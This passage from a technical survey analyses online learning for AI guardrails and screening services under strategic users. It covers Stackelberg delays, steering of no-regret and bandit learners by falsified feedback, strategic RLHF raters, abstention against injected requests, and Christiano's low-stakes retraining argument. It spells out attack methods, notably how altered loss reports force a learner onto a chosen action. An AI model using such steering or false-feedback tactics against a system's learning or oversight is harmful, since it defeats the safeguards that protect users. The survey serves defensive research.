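*Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) shows that a service can remove most of this incentive by reacting more slowly. In its model, a user values a benefit one round from now at γ times an immediate one, where γ is below 1. If the service waits D rounds before reacting to the user's behaviour, everything the user could gain by misleading it is worth at most γ^D/(1 − γ) now. With γ = 0.99 and a delay of 921 rounds, that is less than 0.01. The user will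 then respond almost as if only the current round mattered, so the service needs an algorithm that tolerates small deviations from that behaviour.

The simplest way to create the delay is to run D copies of a learner in rotation, but this can multiply the regret by as much as D. Updating in batches often works better. For strategic classification with d features, Haghtalab and colleagues achieve regret of order √d · T^(3/4)/(1 − γ)^(1/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. Raising γ from 0 to 0.99 multiplies this by about three.

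Reacting more slowly gives a service less protection when other users are hostile. An update delay of 921 would raise Hedge's bound for arbitrary inputs from 1,858 to about 56,000, and a jailbreak would keep working until the next update. How fast a service should react therefore depends on whether patient users or saboteurs pose the greater threat.

### Exploiting the learning rule

An opponent who knows the learning algorithm can also steer it. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies a repeated game between a no-regret learner and an opponent who plans ahead. It compares the opponent's earnings with the Stackelberg value V, which is what the opponent would earn per round by announcing a fixed mix of actions and letting the learner choose its best response.

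The opponent can earn an average payoff arbitrarily close to V against any no-regret learner, as long as none of the learner's actions is redundant. The opponent plays the mix that would earn V, adjusted slightly so that the intended response is strictly the learner's best. Each time the learner responds differently, its regret grows by at least a fixed amount, so it can do this in only a vanishing fraction of rounds.

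In some games, the opponent can earn much more than V. Deng and colleagues give the following example, where each cell shows the opponent's payoff and then the learner's, and s is a positive number close to zero.

| Opponent's action | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, s | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is zero. The opponent profits only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. If the opponent announces that it will play Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, its average payoff from Right is at most zero.

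The opponent can earn about T against a learner that nearly always plays the action with the best total so far, as Hedge and Exp3 do. The opponent plays Top for the first half of the game and Bottom for the second. During the first half, Left builds a small lead over Right, while Middle falls far behind. After the switch to Bottom, Left soon drops below Right, but Middle needs the whole second half to catch up with Right. The learner therefore plays Right for almost all of that half, and the opponent earns 2 in each of those rounds.

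The learner still has almost no regret, because no fixed action would have earned more than about zero over the whole game. But it would have earned about T/2 more by playing Middle instead of Right in the second half. Swap regret includes this loss because it compares the learner with systematic replacements of its own choices.

Deng and colleagues prove that a learner with sublinear swap regret limits the opponent's total payoff over T rounds to VT plus a sublinear amount. If the learner's swap regret is low, each action it plays is close to the best response to the opponent's average behaviour in the rounds where it plays that action. The opponent could have got the same result by announcing that average as a fixed mix, so it earns at most about V per round.

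If the learner has only two actions, low ordinary regret is enough because it implies low swap regret. This applies to a service choosing between two rules, but not to one choosing among 1,000 rules, even if each rule can only allow or block.

Ordinary regret is also enough in constant-sum games, where whatever one side gains the other loses. Anything the opponent earned beyond V would come out of the learner's payoff and count as regret, so a saboteur who wants only to harm the learner can't gain from this kind of steering. The example above isn't constant-sum, because when the learner plays Right instead of Middle against Bottom, the opponent gains 4 per round and the learner loses only 1.

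Low swap regret is necessary as well as sufficient for limiting an opponent's gains in every game. Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) prove in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* that if an algorithm has swap regret R on some sequence, there is a game in which an opponent can earn R/2 more than VT. For the screening service with 1,000 rules, the standard guarantee caps swap regret at 83,000. If the service's actual swap regret were that high, an opponent in some game could gain about 41,500 more than the Stackelberg value allows.

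The problem is harder when the learner has information the opponent cannot see, such as an internal risk estimate. Even if the learner runs a separate algorithm with low swap regret for each possible estimate, in some games the opponent can still earn more than the Stackelberg value by an amount proportional to T. Mansour and colleagues define a stronger measure, polytope swap regret, and keeping it low does limit the opponent. But their bound on it grows with the number of plans, where a plan assigns a decision to every possible estimate. With four decisions and ten possible estimates, there are about a million plans, and the bound exceeds the service's million requests.

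## Users who give false feedback

In every theorem so far, the service learns the true loss of its decisions, however badly users behave in other ways. If it relies on users to report the losses, the guarantee covers only the reported losses. Suppose rule A errs on 2% of requests and rule B on 40%, but users report the reverse. Hedge will settle on rule B. Its regret on the reported losses stays below 1,858, while its true regret is about 380,000.

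With full information, each false report raises Hedge's bound on the true regret by 2, because it can hide at most one of the service's mistakes and add at most one to the best rule's recorded total. C false reports therefore raise the bound from 1,858 to 1,858 + 2C, which is about 22,000 for the 10,000 false reports in the running example.

Lies can do far more damage under bandit feedback, where the service gets reports on a rule only for the requests on which it tried that rule. Anyone who can falsify those few reports can make the best rule look bad.

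### Steering a learner

*Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023) proves that an attacker who can alter the reported losses can make any no-regret bandit algorithm take an action of the attacker's choice in all but a sublinear number of rounds. In each round, the attacker sees the learner's action and the resulting loss, and may replace that loss with any number from 0 to 1. The total size of these changes is also sublinear in the number of rounds. The attacker doesn't need to know which algorithm the learner uses, only how fast its regret grows.

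Suppose the target action's true loss is always at least ρ below the maximum of 1. The attacker leaves reports about the target alone and reports a loss of 1 whenever the learner takes any other action. The proof relies on the learner's own guarantee:

1. The learner sees only the loss of the action it took, so it cannot distinguish this situation from one where every other action really does have a loss of 1.
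2. Its regret guarantee therefore holds for the altered losses. Call the bound R.
3. On the altered losses, each use of another action adds at least ρ to the regret, so the learner uses other actions at most R/ρ times on average.
4. The attacker alters reports only in those rounds, by at most 1 each, so the total cost is also at most R/ρ.

If R is √T and ρ is 0.5, the learner strays from the target in at most 2,000 of a million rounds. If R is T^(2/3), the limit is 20,000. A learner with a better regret rate can be steered with less false feedback, because it has to give up sooner on actions that look bad. Ma and Zhou also prove that an attack designed to work on every algorithm with a given regret rate needs at least this much false feedback against some of them, up to a constant.

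In a test of the attack, Exp3 chose between two actions, one with a constant loss of 0.5 and one with no loss. Over a million rounds, Exp3 normally took the worse action 1.5% of the time. Under attack it did so 98.5% of the time, and the attacker altered the losses by about 14,500 in total. The true regret was therefore about 490,000, more than 30 times the total alteration.

A target action that always has the maximum loss of 1 is harder to promote, because the attacker must also report the target's loss as slightly below 1, by a margin that shrinks over time. Against a learner with √T regret, the total change the attacker makes to the losses and the number of rounds in which the learner picks other actions then both grow as T^(3/4). In one test with such a target, the attacker got Exp3 to pick it in 92.4% of a million rounds by changing the losses by a total of 114,000.

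An attacker can steer an algorithm that keeps its true regret low, because steering can succeed without causing any regret. For example, if two products are equally popular, a seller may want a recommender system to show only one of them, and the system loses nothing by doing so. Ma and Zhou also attacked ExpRb, a variant of Exp3 that tolerates false reports up to a total set in advance. With the total set at about 250,000 for a million rounds, ExpRb still took the target action 63% of the time in the easier test. The attack had to exceed that total to achieve this, so the result does not contradict ExpRb's guarantee.

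Steering takes even less false feedback in stochastic bandits, where each action's rewards are random draws from a fixed distribution. In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) steered two popular algorithms over T rounds with a total change to the rewards that grows only as log T. The attacker makes the other actions look worse than the target. The algorithms try a bad-looking action only about log T times, so the attacker rarely has to intervene. Making the target look better instead would require a false report in almost every round. Ma and Zhou cite similar attacks on contextual bandits, which observe something about the user before each decision.

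All these attackers can alter any report. Jun and colleagues suggest that someone could gain this power where a large system matches rewards to actions or passes them between modules. Ordinary users can falsify only their own reports. If 1% of users lie and are equally likely to encounter every rule, they can make a worse rule look better only if the two rules' error rates differ by about one percentage point or less. This protection weakens if users can see which rule is in force before sending a request, because liars can then send requests only when the rule they want to discredit is in force. Announcing the rule helps against users who disguise their requests, but it is therefore risky when the same users supply the feedback.

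### Corruption budgets

Some algorithms have guarantees that weaken gradually as false reports accumulate. Their bounds depend on C, the sum of the differences between true and reported rewards over all rounds. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, study this for K actions with fixed average rewards. If the learner knows C, it can proceed by elimination:

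1. It tries every remaining action once.
2. It compares the actions' average reported rewards. After n trials, false reports can have moved an action's average by at most C/n.
3. It drops an action only if its average is further behind the best than chance and the false reports together could explain.
4. It repeats this with the remaining actions.

A version of this algorithm has regret of order √(KT log T) + KC. No algorithm can avoid the KC term. Suppose only one action is good, and the attacker makes it look as bad as the rest the first C times the learner tries it. The learner doesn't know which action is the good one, so it may have to try each of the K actions about C times. With ten rules and 10,000 false reports, KC is 100,000, or a tenth of all requests in the example. With 100 rules, KC equals the total number of requests, so the bound guarantees nothing.

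If the liars must commit to their false reports before seeing which action the learner takes, the extra regret is only of order C. The learner can hide its choice by randomising, so the liars waste much of their effort on actions it doesn't take.

Operators rarely know how many reports are false. Without a limit on C, false reports can easily mislead a learner that does well when everyone is honest. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020) gives a short proof using two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.25, while the second gives 0.125 in one scenario and 0.375 in another.

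- In the first world, everyone is honest and each use of the second action adds 0.125 to the regret. A learner whose regret is at most R uses it at most 8R times.
- In the second world, an attacker lowers every reported payment from the second action by 0.25. The two worlds now look the same, so the learner again uses the second action at most 8R times, and the alterations total at most 2R.
- But the second action is better in the second world, so the learner loses 0.125 in nearly every round.

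With R = 1,000 and a million rounds, alterations totalling 2,000 cause a regret of at least 124,000. Wang and colleagues give an algorithm that works when C is unknown, with extra regret of order KC², where K is the number of rules. With ten rules, KC² exceeds a million once C passes about 316.

The operator could instead assume a high value of C. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) notes that an overestimate keeps this kind of guarantee valid but can raise the regret bound. A larger problem is that C usually grows with use. If a constant 1% of reports are false, C is 1% of T, and a bound that contains KC grows in proportion to T.

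### Counting only the honest users

A service that knows which account sent each report can do better. A manipulator can report any loss, so the total regret over all users is a poor measure of how the honest ones fared. *Manipulation-resistant Online Learning* (Christiano, 2017) therefore assumes that some unknown set H of users reports honestly, and bounds the regret on their requests alone. This is the regret on a group, as defined earlier, but the service doesn't need a list of groups or have to decide who is honest, because the bound holds for every set H at once. H can also be a group of people with similar tastes whose preferences conflict with everyone else's.

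The method extends the sleeping experts described earlier, where a rule can be inactive in some rounds. No computer could keep a copy of each rule for every possible set of users, because 10,000 users have 2^10,000 possible sets. Christiano instead has each rule learn which users it should be awake for. A simple version of the algorithm appears in Christiano (2016), in *Collaborative Prediction with Expert Advice*:

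1. The service identifies the user. Each rule has a number z between 0 and 1 for that user, which sets how far it is awake.
2. The service picks a rule with probability proportional to its weight times z.
3. The user reports the loss of every rule.
4. The service updates the weights much as Hedge does. To the extent that a rule was asleep, it receives the service's own average loss, which leaves its share of the total weight unchanged.
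5. Each rule raises its z for this user if it did better than the service's average, and lowers it if it did worse.

If a manipulator keeps reporting high losses for a good rule, the rule becomes inactive for that manipulator's requests, and its weight for everyone else stops falling.

The proof has two parts. First, while a rule is awake, it can beat the service by at most about √(T ln N) mistakes in total, because a larger lead would have shifted the weights towards it. Second, learning when each rule should be awake, rather than knowing H from the start, adds about √(TU) mistakes with U users. The best rule for H therefore beats the service on H's requests by at most their sum, which is of order √(T(ln N + U)). In the example, this is about 100,000 mistakes, or ten per user.

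Christiano's 2017 version starts with every rule awake for everyone, so the algorithm only has to learn which users to ignore for each rule. This replaces the number of users in the bound with the number of manipulators. If each user makes n decisions and a fraction α of users are manipulative, the extra regret per user is of order √(nα). With n = 100 and α = 1%, that is about one extra mistake per honest user, constants aside. Learning from a single user's 100 decisions would give that user a regret of about 26, while pooling data from users known to be honest would reduce it to about 0.3.

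The advantage over a corruption budget grows with time. If each user makes 10,000 decisions instead of 100, the extra regret rises from one mistake to ten, but falls from 1% to 0.1% as a share of decisions. The Hedge bound of 1,858 + 2C would still allow about 2%.

That version's bound depends on the total number of requests, so manipulators can raise it by sending many requests. Another version's bound depends only on the number of requests from honest users, but it needs a rough estimate of the fraction of users who are honest. In the example, this bound is about 2.4 extra mistakes per honest user, again leaving out constants.

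Like Hedge, these methods need to know the loss of every rule. Christiano proves that with bandit feedback and K actions, manipulation can make pooling useless until each user has made about K/2 decisions. With 1,000 actions and 100 requests per user, no algorithm can offer a meaningful guarantee of this kind. The problem is much milder if the 1,000 rules choose among only four decisions, in which case his bound is about five extra mistakes per honest user. *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) also covers users who decide whether to deal with a particular merchant and see the outcome only if they do. That guarantee holds even when a large majority of users are malicious.

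In a safety guardrail, a guarantee for every set H can help people who want dangerous information. They may truthfully report that they disliked being refused, which makes them an "honest" group in Christiano's sense. The service will then learn to satisfy them almost as well as the best rule for them would. The guarantee suits products where the user bears the loss, such as recommendations, but where the harm falls on others, someone other than the user has to measure the loss.

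### The cost of an identity

These bounds depend on the number of manipulative accounts, so they are useful only to the extent that new accounts are hard to create. In the running example, 100 manipulative accounts can cause about 10,000 extra mistakes, an average of 100 per account, ignoring constant factors. The damage grows as the square root of the number of accounts, so doubling the damage takes about 400 accounts.

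If an attacker creates 99 false accounts for every honest one, Christiano's 2016 bound is about √(100 ln 100), or 21 extra mistakes per honest user in 100 decisions. This is close to the 26 for a user who learns alone, so most of the benefit of pooling data is gone. With 10,000 honest users, the attacker would need 990,000 false accounts, which would cost $99,000 at a hypothetical ten cents each. The 100 accounts in the running example would cost $10. The assumption that identities are expensive is therefore reasonable for an attacker who wants to destroy the benefit of pooling, but weak for one who only wants to cause an extra mistake per user.

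One remedy is to use links between accounts, such as friendships on a social network. Christiano gives an algorithm that treats linked users as likely to belong to the same side, so the service can use evidence about one person to judge their friends. This replaces the fraction α in the bound with α_E + (ln d)/d, up to a constant, where α_E is the fraction of links that join an honest user to a manipulator and d is the number of links per user. Links between false accounts don't raise α_E. If half of all accounts are false but only 1% of links are mixed, and everyone has 100 links, the bound falls to about a third of what it would be without using the links.

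The graph doesn't help when manipulators are already rare. With d = 100 links per user, (ln d)/d is 0.046, which is more than the 1% of manipulators in the running example. Each user would need about 650 links before this term fell to 1%. The method also replaces one assumption with another, that honest people are selective about whom they link to.

Christiano suggests charging every user an entry fee and redistributing the money so that new malicious users do no net damage, but leaves how to design such a scheme as an open problem. In the running example, the fee would have to cover the damage from about 100 wrong decisions, and honest newcomers would pay it too.

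### Raters who want to shape the model

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. A rater may have no wish to sabotage the model but still exaggerate to pull it towards their own views. (A later section covers experiments with false feedback in language models.)

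According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), standard methods can in effect combine preferences by a Borda count, in which each option earns points for its position in each voter's ranking. This gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences, just as a voter can hurt a strong rival to their favorite option by ranking it last.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that a single strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad under one existing method. The rater pretends to care intensely about a feature of the answers that matters to nobody, to gain influence over the features that do matter. A method is strategyproof if no rater can ever gain by misreporting. They prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method may achieve only 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction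 in the worst case. The proof builds on a classic voting theorem, that a strategyproof rule for choosing among three or more options must either follow one fixed voter or consider only two fixed options. Either kind of rule can serve most people badly.

One compromise is a method that leaves raters little to gain by lying. It estimates each rater's preferences separately and takes the median for each feature of the answers, so an extreme report counts no more than a moderately high one. It also allows for uncertainty in the estimates by preparing for the worst plausible case. If the model can adjust each feature independently, the most a rater can gain by lying shrinks as one over the square root of the number of comparisons they make. The guarantee on overall quality requires more data because its error term is proportional to k√(d/n), for k raters, d features and n comparisons per rater.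 With 100 raters and ten features, each rater would have to make well over 100,000 comparisons for that term to become small.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) avoids the voting theorem by treating the model's work as a series of choices between two answers. Each person's preferences count as one vote per choice, so exaggeration achieves nothing. Another strategyproof method is to pick a person at random and follow their preferences throughout. Both methods ignore how strongly people feel, and under majority voting a mild preference shared by 51% of people can override a strong preference held by the other 49%.

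These methods combine conflicting tastes. If the question has a correct answer, the service can instead learn whom to trust. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) considers workers who report, for example, whether a road is congested, and who may misreport to gain influence or pay. A common method for estimating workers' reliability has regret proportional to T in this setting. Taking the median does too, because it never gives full weight to the most accurate worker, even when everyone is honest. Hao and Duan's method adjusts each worker's weight according to how accurate their reports turn out to be. They prove that this makes honesty the best strategy and achieves regret of order √T, even if only one worker reports in each round.

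Each round here is an update cycle. A platform that updates weekly has only 52 rounds a year, and √52 is about 7, so the average regret falls slowly. The method also requires the platform to find out the truth afterwards. Road sensors make this possible for traffic, but no sensor measures whether a chatbot's advice was good. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to older schemes for such cases, which use payments to encourage honest reports. One type, output agreement, rewards raters whose answers match, so it also rewards raters who have agreed on the same lie.

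## Learners that may decline to answer

The guardrail with an adjustable cutoff could be wrong on every request because it had to either allow or block each one. Many services can also pass a doubtful request to a human reviewer or a more cautious model. Theorists call this abstention. If abstaining on a hostile request carries no penalty, a service can avoid nearly all of those mistakes.

### The injection model

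Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, start from cases like a doctor who faces unfamiliar symptoms and does better to admit it than to guess. In their model, the adversary first fixes a probability distribution for ordinary requests and picks one rule from the class as the right one. Each round then has three steps:

1. The adversary decides whether to insert a request of its own. If it doesn't, an ordinary request arrives at random from the distribution.
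2. The service sees the request but not where it came from. It allows the request, blocks it or abstains.
3. The service learns whether the request was harmful. This label is truthful even for inserted requests.

The adversary may insert any number of requests. Wrongly allowing or blocking any request counts as a mistake, but abstaining counts as one only if the request was ordinary. Such an abstention is called wrongful below.

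The problem is hard when the adversary inserts some of the requests but not all of them, because the service never finds out which requests were ordinary and can rarely tell by looking at a single request. If there were no inserted requests, the service would be learning from random data, where a small VC dimension is enough. If every request were inserted, it could abstain each time without penalty.

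Cutoffs are the simplest case. The service abstains whenever a score falls between the highest score known to be harmless and the lowest known to be harmful. Outside that gap only one label is possible, so the service never makes a mistake. The adversary that kept halving the range of possible cutoffs now always picks scores inside the gap, and the service abstains each time without penalty.

Ordinary requests rarely fall in the gap. Among any n of them, only the two closest to the correct cutoff, one on each side, could lie in the gap that the others leave. Ordinary requests come in random order, so the probability that the latest is one of those two is at most 2/n. Inserted requests can only narrow the gap. Over a million requests, the expected number of wrongful abstentions is at most about 28.

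Answering only when certain doesn't work for richer classes. Suppose a rule may block several separate bands of scores. Almost any new score could then lie in a narrow band that the service hasn't discovered, so the service would almost always abstain. Goel and colleagues suggest guessing when the nearest known scores on both sides have the same label. A wrong guess reveals an unknown band, or an unknown gap between bands, so the number of bands limits the number of mistakes. The general algorithms also guess only when a mistake would rule out a lot.

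### When the service knows its ordinary traffic

Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, turn this idea into a guarantee for every class with a finite VC dimension d. Suppose first that the service knows the distribution of ordinary requests. Let V be the set of rules that its mistakes have not yet ruled out, and let ρ_k be the probability that the rules in V can label k fresh ordinary requests in every possible way. The remaining uncertainty is

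Θ(V) = 1 + βρ₁ + β²ρ₂ + … + β^d ρ_d,

where β is a positive number that the service chooses. The sum stops at d because no set of more than d requests can be labelled in every way.

When a request arrives, the service splits V into the rules that classify it as harmless and those that classify it as harmful, and calculates Θ for each part. If both values exceed three-quarters of Θ(V), the service abstains. Otherwise it uses the classification from the part with the larger value, and discards that part if the classification turns out to be wrong.

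The bound on mistakes takes one step. Θ starts at no more than (1 + β)^d and never falls below 1, because the right rule always stays in V. After each mistake, at most three-quarters of Θ remains. Whatever the adversary inserts, this gives

Mistakes ≤ d ln(1 + β) / ln(4/3).

The bound on wrongful abstentions takes three:

- If both parts of V can label some set of requests in every way, then V can label that set together with the new request in every way. The two parts' values therefore add up to at most Θ(V) plus an extra term for such enlarged sets.
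- The service abstains only if the two values add up to more than 1.5 Θ(V), so the extra term must exceed half of Θ(V).
- If the new request is ordinary, k fresh requests plus the new one are simply k + 1 ordinary requests. The extra term then averages ρ₁ + βρ₂ + … + β^(d−1)ρ_d, which is at most Θ(V)/β. It can exceed half of Θ(V) with a probability of at most 2/β.

Over T rounds, the expected number of wrongful abstentions is at most 2T/β. A linear classifier with nine features has VC dimension d = 10. With β = T = 1,000,000, the service makes at most about 480 mistakes and an average of at most two wrongful abstentions. Raising β to 100 million lowers the limit on average wrongful abstentions to 0.02 but raises the limit on mistakes to about 640. Both bounds hold against an adaptive adversary.

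Goel and colleagues' algorithm tracked one ρ_k at a time, starting with k = d, and restarted its mistake count whenever it moved to the next. Its bounds were d² ln T mistakes and 6d wrongful abstentions, or about 1,400 and 60 in this example. Goel and colleagues conjectured that the number of mistakes need only grow in proportion to d, which the newer bound confirms. Before the newer bound was published, *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) corrected inaccuracies in the 2023 proofs.

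The cutoff example shows why the VC dimension is enough. Here d = 1, and ρ₁ is the share of ordinary requests that fall in the gap. If ordinary scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the halving attack causes exactly 20 mistakes. By then the gap contains fewer than one in a million ordinary requests, and the service abstains on the rest of the attack. The Littlestone dimension counts every distinction an adversary could exploit, however fine, whereas Θ counts only those that affect a noticeable share of ordinary requests, since the service can handle the others by abstaining.

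The assumption that the algorithm knows the distribution is strong, because the algorithm needs exact probabilities, some of them extremely small. Edelman and Goel (2026) point out in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that estimating such probabilities in the obvious way takes a number of samples that grows as T to a power proportional to d.

### When ordinary traffic is unknown

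A service could try to estimate the distribution from its logs, but the logs also contain the inserted requests. An adversary can insert many copies of a request whose label is already clear, making the doubtful requests look like a tiny share of the traffic even though ordinary users' requests have not changed.

Edelman and Goel proved in February 2026 that a learner that doesn't know the distribution must do worse than one that does, even for a class with a VC dimension of 1. The requests in their construction are the points of a tree, and each rule blocks the points on one path down from the root. Suppose there are a million requests and every point has 1,000 branches. The adversary picks a path at random and divides the requests into 1,000 blocks. In each block, the requests are drawn at random from the 1,000 points just below the current point on the path, and exactly one of those points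 is harmful. One block, also picked at random, consists of ordinary requests, and the adversary inserted the other 999 blocks.

The service cannot tell the blocks apart. Until the harmful point appears, allowing a new point has at least a one in 1,000 chance of being a mistake, and abstaining has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrongful. This holds for a constant fraction of the million requests, so the total number of errors is on the order of 1,000, or √T. A service that knew the distribution could identify the ordinary block, make at most one mistake there, and abstain everywhere else without penalty.

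The same month, *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first guarantee for every class with a finite VC dimension when the distribution is unknown. Goel and colleagues had covered only classes with a VC dimension of 1 and axis-aligned rectangles. Yu and Blanchard's method runs a separate learner for every possible guess about which past requests were ordinary, then combines them so that the result is not much worse than the learner with the correct guess.

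Against an oblivious adversary, this gives T^(3α) mistakes and d²·T^(1−α) wrongful abstentions, ignoring logarithms, for any α from 0 to 1/3. With α = 1/4, both bounds grow as T^(3/4), which is about 32,000 for a million requests, but with d = 10 the factor d² raises the bound on abstentions above a million. Yu and Blanchard extended the lower bound, showing that every learner has at least T^α mistakes or at least T^(1−α) wrongful abstentions, up to constants.

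Blanchard and colleagues closed the gap nine months later by counting instead of guessing. Call a set of past requests unresolved if the labels of all the other past requests still leave the rules free to label it in every way. The new measure of uncertainty adds up β^(size of the set) over all unresolved sets, with β now well below 1. It is a count and not a share of the traffic, so inserted copies can't dilute it. The service applies the same three-quarters test as before. In a simplified version, the proof goes as follows:

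- Each new request multiplies the measure by at most 1 + β, each mistake cuts it by at least a quarter, and it never falls below 1. There can therefore be at most about 3.5βT mistakes.
- In any history, there are at most about 2d/β requests on which the service would have abstained if they had come last. Ordinary requests come in random order, so the i-th of them is in this group with a probability of at most about 2d/(βi).

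With d = 10 and β = √(d/T), this version guarantees at most about 10,900 mistakes and 39,000 wrongful abstentions in a million requests. The full version gives older requests more weight, which removes a logarithmic factor from the bound on abstentions and gives a trade-off between T^α mistakes and d·T^(1−α) wrongful abstentions, for any 0 ≤ α < 1. The table shows this trade-off for d = 10 and a million requests, leaving out constants.

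| α | Mistakes | Wrongful abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 32 | 316,000 |
| 1/2 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 3/4 | 32,000 | 316 |

Blanchard and colleagues also use d copies of the tree construction, run side by side, to prove that no learner can improve on this trade-off by more than a constant factor for every class. But the constant is large. For d = 10 and a million requests, the explicit lower bound is only about three errors in total, while the algorithm's upper bound is tens of thousands, so the best achievable figure could be far below what the algorithm guarantees.

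### Adaptive adversaries and hidden labels

The argument from random order fails if the adversary adapts its insertions to earlier ordinary requests, because swapping two ordinary requests would then also change what the adversary inserted after them. Edelman and Goel's method avoids this problem for linear classifiers with two features, with combined errors of order T^(2/3). It answers when a few past examples are enough to certify a label, whatever else the adversary has added to the history.

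For certain structured classes, including linear classifiers with any number of features p, Blanchard and colleagues achieve almost the same trade-off against adaptive adversaries as against oblivious ones. But their bound on mistakes contains an extra term of order p⁵(ln T)⁵, where T is the number of requests. With nine features, this term exceeds T until T reaches about a trillion. It is still unknown whether every class with a finite VC dimension is learnable against adaptive adversaries.

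*Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) gives a bound for linear classifiers that becomes useful much sooner. The method encloses each rule in a bracket, a pair of rules in which one is at least as strict as the original and the other at least as lenient. A learner that answers only when the two agree never makes a mistake unless the original rule does. At regular intervals, the service builds a finite list of brackets that together contain every rule in the class. The two rules in each bracket must agree on all past requests. The service then uses Hedge to choose among the brackets.

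The service doesn't need to know which past requests were ordinary, because the two rules of a bracket agree on the whole log. They therefore agree on the ordinary requests in it and rarely disagree on new ordinary requests. With nine features, a million requests and α = 1/4, the bounds are about 4,800 mistakes and 66,000 wrongful abstentions, up to constant factors. The method also covers neural networks whose units output only 0 or 1. It requires a reasonably short list of brackets, which is impossible for some classes with a VC dimension of only 2.

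A service that abstains may never learn whether the request was harmful. This makes no difference if the service knows the distribution of ordinary requests, because the algorithm updates only after mistakes. If the service doesn't know the distribution and the adversary is oblivious, Blanchard and colleagues get the same trade-off, but with additional wrongful abstentions of order d(ln 2T)³. For d = 10, this additional term is roughly 30,000, which is more than the main term when α is 1/2.

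These results still assume that the service learns the truth about every request it blocks, so a guardrail would need someone to check those requests.

### How realistic the assumptions are

Most of these algorithms permanently discard any rule that a label contradicts, so a single false label can eliminate the correct rule. Suppose the correct cutoff is 0.5 and a user falsely reports that a request with a score of 0.1 was harmful. Only cutoffs up to 0.1 remain. A truthful report that a request at 0.3 was harmless then eliminates those too, leaving none. The same thing happens with truthful labels if no rule in the class is perfect.

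Heinzler gave the first analysis with labels that are sometimes wrong at random, but only for cutoffs. Montasser's method tolerates arbitrary labels, because Hedge reduces weights instead of discarding rules. Its guarantee is a bound on regret, with abstentions counted as no loss. With α = 1/3, both the regret and the wrongful abstentions grow as T^(2/3), ignoring logarithms. For nine features and a million requests, they come to about 123,000 and 44,000 respectively, up to constant factors. As with Hedge, C false reports can raise the bound on the true regret by 2C.

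Whether it is reasonable not to count abstentions on inserted requests depends on the application. Blanchard and colleagues give branch prediction as an example where it is. To save time, a processor guesses which way a program will branch and starts work before it has evaluated the condition. If it waits instead, it is no slower than a processor that never guesses, and the right answer always appears moments later. Ignoring abstentions is less reasonable when people have to review them. An attacker could insert 500,000 strange requests that all go to human reviewers, and none of that work would count in the theorem.

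Honest users' requests can also count as inserted. The distribution of ordinary requests is fixed at the start, so questions about a drug approved last week may fall outside it, and the service could then refuse them all without penalty. Heinzler notes that the learner can't calculate its own abstention error, since it is never told which requests were inserted. An operator therefore can't use the logs to check whether the service meets its bound on wrongful abstentions.

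Like regret bounds, these bounds limit only totals, so they do little to protect a particular person. In the injection model, an attacker who sends thousands of requests to cause one mistake barely changes the total, but that doesn't help the person harmed by the mistake. Edelman and Goel contrast their result with earlier work on attackers who add correctly labelled training examples to make a classifier fail on one chosen case. Without abstention, linear classifiers with only two features can be vulnerable to this attack.

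Most of these algorithms require too much computation to use in practice. With d = 10 and a million past requests, there are about 3 × 10⁵³ sets of ten requests that could be unresolved. For nine features, Montasser's list would contain roughly 10⁶⁵ brackets. Blanchard and colleagues leave efficient algorithms as an open problem. Cutoffs are an exception because the service only has to store the two scores at the edges of the gap.

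Even with unlimited computing power, the guarantees would not extend to a whole language model. With a known distribution and a million requests, the bound allows about 48 mistakes per unit of VC dimension, or about 192,000 for a linear classifier that reads 4,000 internal activations of a frozen model. Once the VC dimension reaches about 21,000, the bound exceeds the number of requests and guarantees nothing. The VC dimension of a neural network typically grows at least in proportion to its number of weights.

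## Mistakes that cannot be undone

The bounds so far limit how many mistakes a learner makes, and even the good bounds allow dozens. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the worst mistake can do.

### When no single decision matters much

Paul Christiano has described conditions under which a service could rely on retraining alone. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and care only about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. Let ρ be the largest loss that one decision can cause, including through its later consequences, and let k be the update delay. Christiano aims to keep the total loss over T decisions, compared with an aligned model (one that does what its operators want), to at most order ρk√T.

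The argument replaces the aligned model with the real system one decision at a time. Let V_t be the expected utility if the real system makes the first t decisions and the aligned model makes the rest.

- V₀ is what the aligned model would have achieved on its own, and V_T is what the real system achieves. The total loss is V₀ − V_T.
- This equals (V₀ − V₁) + (V₁ − V₂) + … + (V_{T−1} − V_T). The two terms in each bracket differ only in who makes one decision, so each bracket is the cost of that decision and is at most ρ.
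- The trainer uses these costs as the losses for gradient descent. If the losses are convex, the aligned model is fixed and every correction arrives before the next decision, the costs add up to at most order ρ√T.

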